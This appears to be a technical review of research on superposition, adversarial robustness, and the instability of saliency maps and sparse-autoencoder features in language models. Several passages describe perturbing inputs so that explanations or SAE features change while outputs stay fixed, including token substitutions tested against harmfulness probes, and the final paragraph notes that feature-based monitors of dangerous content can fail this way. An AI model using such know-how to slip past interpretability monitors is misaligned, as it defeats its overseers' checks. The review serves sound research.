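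Suppose a network stores four classes, with one input value each, in two dimensions as opposite pairs. Class 1 points along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1), class 3 along (−1, 0) and class 4 along (0, −1). The score of class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score of class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.1), these scores are 0.6 and 0.3, and the network correctly answers class 1. An attacker who lowers x₁ and x₄ by 0.08 and raises x₂ and x₃ by 0.08 produces (0.52, 0.48, 0.08, 0.02). Class 1 still has the largest input, but the scores are now 0.44 and 0.46, so the network answers class 2. Half of the perturbation went into the inputs for classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. With four hidden dimensions, each score would equal its own input, and the network's answer could change only when the correct answer did.

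In general, the best l2 perturbation from class s to class t is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where Wₑ is the compressing matrix and w_s and w_t are the directions that produce the two scores. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, compared with about 0 for random directions. That agreement is weak evidence for superposition by itself, because the formula is simply the gradient of a linear network and holds with or without overlap.

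The control experiments are more convincing. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Adding classes at a fixed width steadily reduced robust accuracy. When training forced one class's representation to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not perturb its inputs.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. With independent inputs, two networks trained from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on the other. Correlations between the inputs forced the networks towards the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

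Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers trained on images. For each successful attack they recorded how the perturbation pushed the score of every class, and compared this with the pattern that the overlaps between class directions predict. They left out the original and the target class, whose scores have to move in the expected way. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, they found:

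| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Part of this trend follows from geometry, because all ten scores are linear functions of the values in the narrow layer. With only two such values, a shift that changes an image's classification from "truck" to "car" will almost inevitably move the other eight scores in the predicted pattern, whatever made the image easy to attack. The correlation therefore describes how an attack passes through the last layer, but doesn't explain why tiny pixel changes alter that layer's values so much. The same trend appeared in a network without a narrow layer, where the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as strong weight decay reduced the number of directions the network used from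 29 to 6.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. This counts against the idea that overlap between classes is these transformers' main weakness, though features in earlier layers may still have interfered with one another.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability. Other work shows that models can be vulnerable without it. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of 3s and 7s was vulnerable although it had no hidden layer in which features could overlap. Random ReLU networks are vulnerable even though they have learned no features.

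Min and Vidal's averaging network is a borderline case of superposition. The attack on it adds up many small changes, much as in the toy model, but nobody could tell from its two neurons which cluster an input came from. Shi and colleagues count features as superposed only if a decoder can recover them, so by their definition this network is fragile without superposition.

### Counting effective features

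Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, challenged the claim that robustness always reduces superposition. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate pᵢ, the share of its total activity that comes from feature i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If the shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, F is 3.4, because the weaker features count for less. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so the second case scores 1.7 in a layer of two neurons. A score above 1 means that features have to share dimensions.

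On 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights. Bereska and colleagues then applied it to networks trained against PGD attacks of increasing strength and compared each with an undefended network.

| Network or task | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Two-class tasks | up to twice as many |
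| Ten-class tasks | up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer with 8 neurons | fewer on every task |
| One hidden layer with 512 neurons | more, even with ten classes |
| Full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| Full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | up to four times as many |

Whether adversarial training adds or removes features may depend on how much capacity a network has for its task. A wide network with an easy task can add features that help it withstand attacks, while a narrow one with a hard task has to drop some. In a ResNet-18 cut to a quarter of its width, the number of features in the deep layers no longer grew. Capacity does not explain all the results, however. On three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features but stronger training reduced it below its starting value, and some two-class networks ended up with fewer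 features than three-class ones.

The count depends heavily on the autoencoder. When Bereska and colleagues used too weak a sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder's dictionary, because single features split into several. With a stronger penalty it levelled off, and with an excessive one the features vanished. They therefore trust comparisons only between networks analysed with identical settings. Even those comparisons may be unreliable here, because Gorton and Lewis found that robust networks are easier to reconstruct, so the same settings may suit a robust network better than an ordinary one.

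The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and ResNet-18 has to distinguish them using 512 dimensions. By Bereska and colleagues' reasoning, a network this crowded should lose features under adversarial training. The studies also measured different things. Reconstruction error reflects how well a fixed number of active features describes the activity, while F reflects how evenly the activity is spread over all the features. Both can change while the overlap between features stays the same.

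More features do not always mean more interference. A layer of 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still represent each one in its own orthogonal direction. The increases in F show that a network can become robust without reducing its number of features, but they do not rule out interference as one cause of fragility.

### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training lowers superposition by discarding features that are useful but not robust. The experiments use the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden values. At each of four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained network stored fewer features than the ordinary one. Elimadi left out levels of 0.98 and above, where both networks stored all the features.

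To find out which features disappear, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, labelling the first group robust and the second non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The data largely guarantee the exact match, because the strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones. The 70 weak features together contribute only 0.26% of the total squared-error loss (70 × 0.2² = 2.8, against 30 × 6² = 1,080), so ignoring them has almost no effect on the loss. The attacker may move an input by 10% of the average input length, which is about 0.9 at a sparsity of 0.90 and more at lower sparsity. That is more than enough to erase or fake any weak feature, since none is larger than 0.2, while a strong feature is at least 4.7 when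 present. The labels therefore reflect feature size, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features by how they predict a class, and this model has no classes. Elimadi acknowledges that the labels are only an approximation.

The paper also reports that the dropped features had the most harmful interference, but its formula doesn't measure interference between features. The formula uses WWᵀ, which compares hidden units with one another. Because W has 20 rows and 100 columns, that matrix is 20 × 20, whereas comparing features takes the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. The paper defines interference using the columns of W, so the formula may be a misprint and the calculation correct. The published code only generates the data, so it doesn't show which matrix was used.

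Even with the right matrix, the measure would be questionable. It sums signed overlaps, so a feature that overlaps by 0.5 with one neighbour and by −0.5 with another scores zero, though an attacker can use both. Elimadi also rescales W before measuring, and the column of a dropped feature has a length below 0.01, so its direction may be mostly left over from training. None of this affects the count of dropped features.

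Elimadi's account also suggests another explanation for the toy experiments. Adversarial training may remove features because they are individually easy to disturb, which would reduce superposition as a side effect. Robustness would then rise as superposition fell, even if interference did little harm. The controls in Stevinson and colleagues' small classifier are better evidence that interference itself does damage.

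### Unreadable neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, but neurons can also be hard to interpret without it. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore do not treat neurons that respond to several features as evidence of superposition.

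Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons, so each neuron responds to more features. Yet Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also cut the number of effective features by up to half, perhaps because the redundant copies took up the available room. They also argue that having fewer features cannot be the only reason robust networks look more interpretable, since some robust networks have more. They suggest that features closer to human perception may replace shortcuts that mean nothing to people, but they did not measure how interpretable the features were.

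### The missing experiment

A decisive test would reduce superposition in real networks without adversarial training and see whether they become more robust. One could train image classifiers on the same data to the same clean accuracy, with some designed to have less overlap between features in their hidden layers, and measure their robust accuracy with AutoAttack. If interference is the main cause of fragility, the networks with less overlap should score well above the 0% that ordinary networks score at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Because many changes to a network alter its gradients, the test would also need a control whose architecture is changed by the same amount without reducing the overlap.

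No such experiment appears to have been published. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues still considered it an open question how common this cause of vulnerability is in deep networks. Stevinson and colleagues' work with narrow layers comes closest, but those layers change only the last step of the computation.

Bereska and colleagues suggest activation functions that discourage superposition. Shi and colleagues describe another possible approach, a method by Kong and colleagues that splits neurons into several with fewer inputs each, while keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. The method made neurons less mixed and improved accuracy, including in convolutional networks, although splitting at random worked nearly as well.

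*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) changed the features of real networks, but it tested robustness to wrong training labels. It trained linear classifiers on ordinary features and on the more separated features of a sparse autoencoder. With 90% label noise on a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 34.4% with the ordinary features and 45.9% with the separated ones. With clean labels, the two were nearly equal. Label noise doesn't change the images, so these gains are little evidence of robustness to an attacker who changes the pixels.

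## How stable are explanations under small changes of the input?

An explanation can change drastically while the network's answer stays the same. Saliency maps change mainly because the network's own gradient differs between nearly identical inputs. For the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find inside language models, some of the change comes from the model and some from the autoencoder, and recent tests only partly separate the two causes.

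The two-neuron example network shows the effect. At (1.55, 1.5), in the right wedge, the score is 3 and the gradient is (0, 2), so only x₂ matters. At (1.45, 1.55), in the top wedge, the score is also 3, but the gradient is (1, 1), so both inputs matter equally. The two points differ by at most 0.1 in each input, and both are at least 1.5 away from the decision boundary. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) is no more stable. It attributes none of the score to x₁ at the first point and 1.45 of the 3 at the second, because the line from the origin to each point stays inside one wedge.

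### Redrawing a saliency map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly and searched for perturbations that changed the saliency map without changing the predicted class. They measured how many of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Even when every pixel moved randomly up or down by 8 brightness steps, fewer than 30% stayed there on average. Deliberate perturbations of the same size changed the maps more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, which the network still classified correctly, the most salient area moved to a cloud above the truck. Of the three explanation methods they compared, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

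The 30% figure makes the effect of random noise look larger than it is. Noise changed the ranking of individual pixels but mostly preserved the overall shape of the maps, whereas the deliberate attacks moved the whole bright area.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Their attack minimises

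‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, h is the explanation, hᵗ is the target map and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second, weighted by γ, holds the output still. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the saliency map of a cat.

They ran the attack on 100 randomly chosen images for each of six explanation methods. The classification never changed, the median change in the output was about 0.001, and the altered images closely resembled the originals. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10. Both groups had to replace ReLU with softplus while searching for the perturbation, because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each region, so its derivative there is zero and can't guide the search. They then tested the altered images on the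 original ReLU networks.

### Bends in the surface of equal score

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the manipulation geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker can therefore change the explanation but keep the output by moving along the surface to a point where the gradient has a different direction. In the example network, the inputs with a score of 3 form a horizontal line in the right wedge and a diagonal one in the top wedge, and the two lines meet in a corner at (1.5, 1.5). Any ReLU network has such corners, where the curvature is infinite and a tiny step can turn the gradient by a large angle.

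For a softplus network, they proved that the direction of the gradient changes by at most βCd. Here d is the length of the shortest path along the surface, C depends on the weights, and β is the sharpness of the softplus. A smaller β rounds the corners and tightens the limit. They therefore propose leaving the network as it is and using softplus only to compute the explanation. Doing this in the example network steadies the gradient considerably:

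| Activation used for the explanation | Gradient at (1.55, 1.5) | Gradient at (1.45, 1.55) | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 45° |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.38, 1.62) | (0.73, 1.27) | 17° |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.44, 1.47) | (0.48, 1.43) | 2° |

In the experiments, lowering β to about 1 recovered the original map from a manipulated image. Attacks that directly targeted the smoothed maps were much less successful than attacks on the plain maps. SmoothGrad was about as robust but needed 10 to 50 times the computation.

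The smoothed map describes the point itself less exactly. At (1.55, 1.5), it gives x₁ a weight of 0.44, although a small change in x₁ does not affect the score there. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single neuron, smoothing is the same as averaging the ReLU gradient over random noise, so the result describes the neighbourhood of the point.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the instability to the large number of input values. They show that for a single neuron followed by a smooth function, a small perturbation can change the importance scores by an amount that grows with the number of inputs. But all the scores change by the same factor, so normalising the map, as they did in their experiments, removes the change. Changing the relative importance of pixels requires at least two neurons with different weights.

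### Wider regions of constant gradient

Training can also move the corners away from the data. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute how far an input can move before a ReLU network's gradient could change. If neuron j has total zⱼ and that total has gradient ∇zⱼ, the l2 radius is

min over j of |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖.

In the example network it is 0.71 at (2, 1) but only 0.035 at (1.55, 1.5). Croce and colleagues enlarged the same distance to make robustness easier to prove. Lee and colleagues wanted stable explanations, so their penalty ignores the decision boundary and needs no labels. It adds the average over all neurons of

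‖∇zⱼ‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |zⱼ|)

to the training loss. The first part makes each neuron respond less steeply to the input, and the second keeps its total away from zero, where it would switch on or off.

The penalty requires the input gradient of every neuron, which ordinary backpropagation computes slowly. Lee and colleagues instead fix the activation pattern, which makes each total a linear function of the input. Its derivative with respect to one input value is then the difference between two forward passes, one with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, and one with zeros everywhere. Sampling three input values per step kept training at a little over twice the usual cost. On handwritten digits, a four-layer network gave these results:

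| Training | Accuracy | Median l2 radius | Regions containing the 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The radius grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. It is still tiny, since an l2 change of 0.03 amounts to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.001. With the stronger penalty, some regions also contained different digits that look alike, such as 1s and 7s. In a recurrent network that identified speakers, the radius grew about 4-fold at equal accuracy and 20-fold with a one-point loss.

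The exact radius took too much computation to find for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of 256 kinds of object, so Lee and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for the perturbation of up to 8/256 per pixel that changed the gradient most. The algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, and it may miss the worst case. The median change it found was only 6% smaller with the penalty than without it. The perturbations changed the predicted class of only about 40 of the 1,024 images in either network, so explanations were far easier to change than predictions.

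A model with a stable gradient can still lack robust predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier of 3s and 7s has the same gradient at every input, so nobody can manipulate its saliency map, but its predictions were very easy to change.

### Features inside language models

Explanations of a language model's internals often come from an SAE or a transcoder, which uses similar features to reproduce the computation of one block. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much the set of the 20 most active features changes under paraphrasing in five model families. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced every content word before a chosen target word, or had another model rephrase the sentence. The overlap below is the number of features on both top-20 lists divided by the number on either, averaged over layers. Keeping 14 of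 the 20 features gives 14/26 ≈ 0.54.

| Model | Tool | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
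| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures describe points found by a search, and those points may not match any real sentence. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activity for every paraphrase, drew the smallest box that contained all the results, and ran PGD inside it to find the point with the least overlap. That point can combine the most extreme values from different paraphrases. In their main example, a request about how to "culture a sample", four features related to biology disappeared from the top eight at a point the search found, not in the sentence with "someone" changed to "somebody". The table therefore probably overstates how much an actual paraphrase changes the features.

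They also used a verifier to bound the reconstruction gap, the largest error the SAE or transcoder can make in any single value anywhere in the box. For the SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2, training on this worst case cut the certified gap by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The improvement depends on the size of the box. When every sentence had a box of radius 0.01, retraining raised the median certified gap from 11 to 30. At a radius of 0.1, it lowered the gap from 320 to 95. The retrained SAE probably reconstructs ordinary activity less accurately, which matters most when the box is small.

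Even after this training, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably stay in the top 20. The true number may be higher, because the proof uses the highest value of every competing feature, and these values may not all occur at the same point. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

### Features that drop out

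Researchers can check an SAE against the model's own activity. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B by replacing or adding a single token. In their main test, on Gemma 2 9B, this left only 20% to 30% of the most active features unchanged. They also trained linear classifiers on each model's activity to detect one broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and usually less than 2.5.

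So the features changed while at least one important property remained easy to read from the model. The rest of the activity may also have changed, since the new token could be any word and a different word should change some features. A gentler test replaced one word with a synonym chosen by another language model. The overlap between the most active features fell to about 70%, but none of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked switched on or off.

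*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a sentence stays active on its paraphrases in TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. For GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced this rate from 65% to 50% for rare features, while the number of features in the dictionary made almost no difference. Common features stayed active at least 95% of the time in the settings compared.

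The cause resembles crossing a border between linear regions, because a small change can switch which features are active. With k = 2 and feature scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the third feature is off, but lowering the second score by 0.1 and raising the third by 0.1 turns the third on and the second off. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Training the SAE to rank active features above their closest competitors raised the rate for rare features by 8.8 points. The experiment that varied k while keeping the language model and the paraphrases fixed is the clearest evidence that the SAE itself causes some of the instability. A larger k also made reconstruction more accurate, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone can make rare features less reliable.

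Some features disappear when a description becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares the features active on a noun before and after adding adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing the shovel features. SAEs with large dictionaries behaved this way on artificial data, but on language models the noun lost some of its features. TopK SAEs cannot always keep the old features, because they keep a fixed number active and each new feature replaces an old one.

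*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that SAE features also change when the model's weights are stored at lower precision, even though the input and the SAE stay fixed.

### Faulty explanation or fragile network?

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a manipulated saliency map does not mean that the method is broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and the maps differ because the sensitivity differs. Both gradients in the example network are also correct, and the error comes from applying one of them outside its linear region. Under the local formula x₁ + x₂ at (1.45, 1.55), raising x₁ by 1 would take the score from 3 to 4. The score reaches only 3.1, because the formula stops applying once x₁ passes 1.55.

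How stable an explanation needs to be thus depends on its use. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argues that an explanation has to be stable near an input if people use it to predict what the model does there. But an engineer who wants to know why one image was easy to attack needs the exact local gradient, even if it is unstable.

A correct gradient can also mislead through its components in directions in which real data never vary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's owner can choose these components freely without changing any answer on real data. Melamed and colleagues showed that even without such manipulation, ordinary training leaves the random starting weights in place along these directions, so part of a saliency map may be left over from before training.

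Changes in the features that SAEs and transcoders report should be judged against changes in the activity they are meant to describe. If a paraphrase changes that activity substantially, a faithful tool should report different features. If the activity barely changes but features swap places at a cutoff, the tool is at fault. A monitor that looks for dangerous features can fail in either case, but retraining the SAE fixes only the second kind of failure. Ladner and Althoff note that an SAE with the same features active on every input would be perfectly stable but useless, so stability alone is little evidence of a good explanation.
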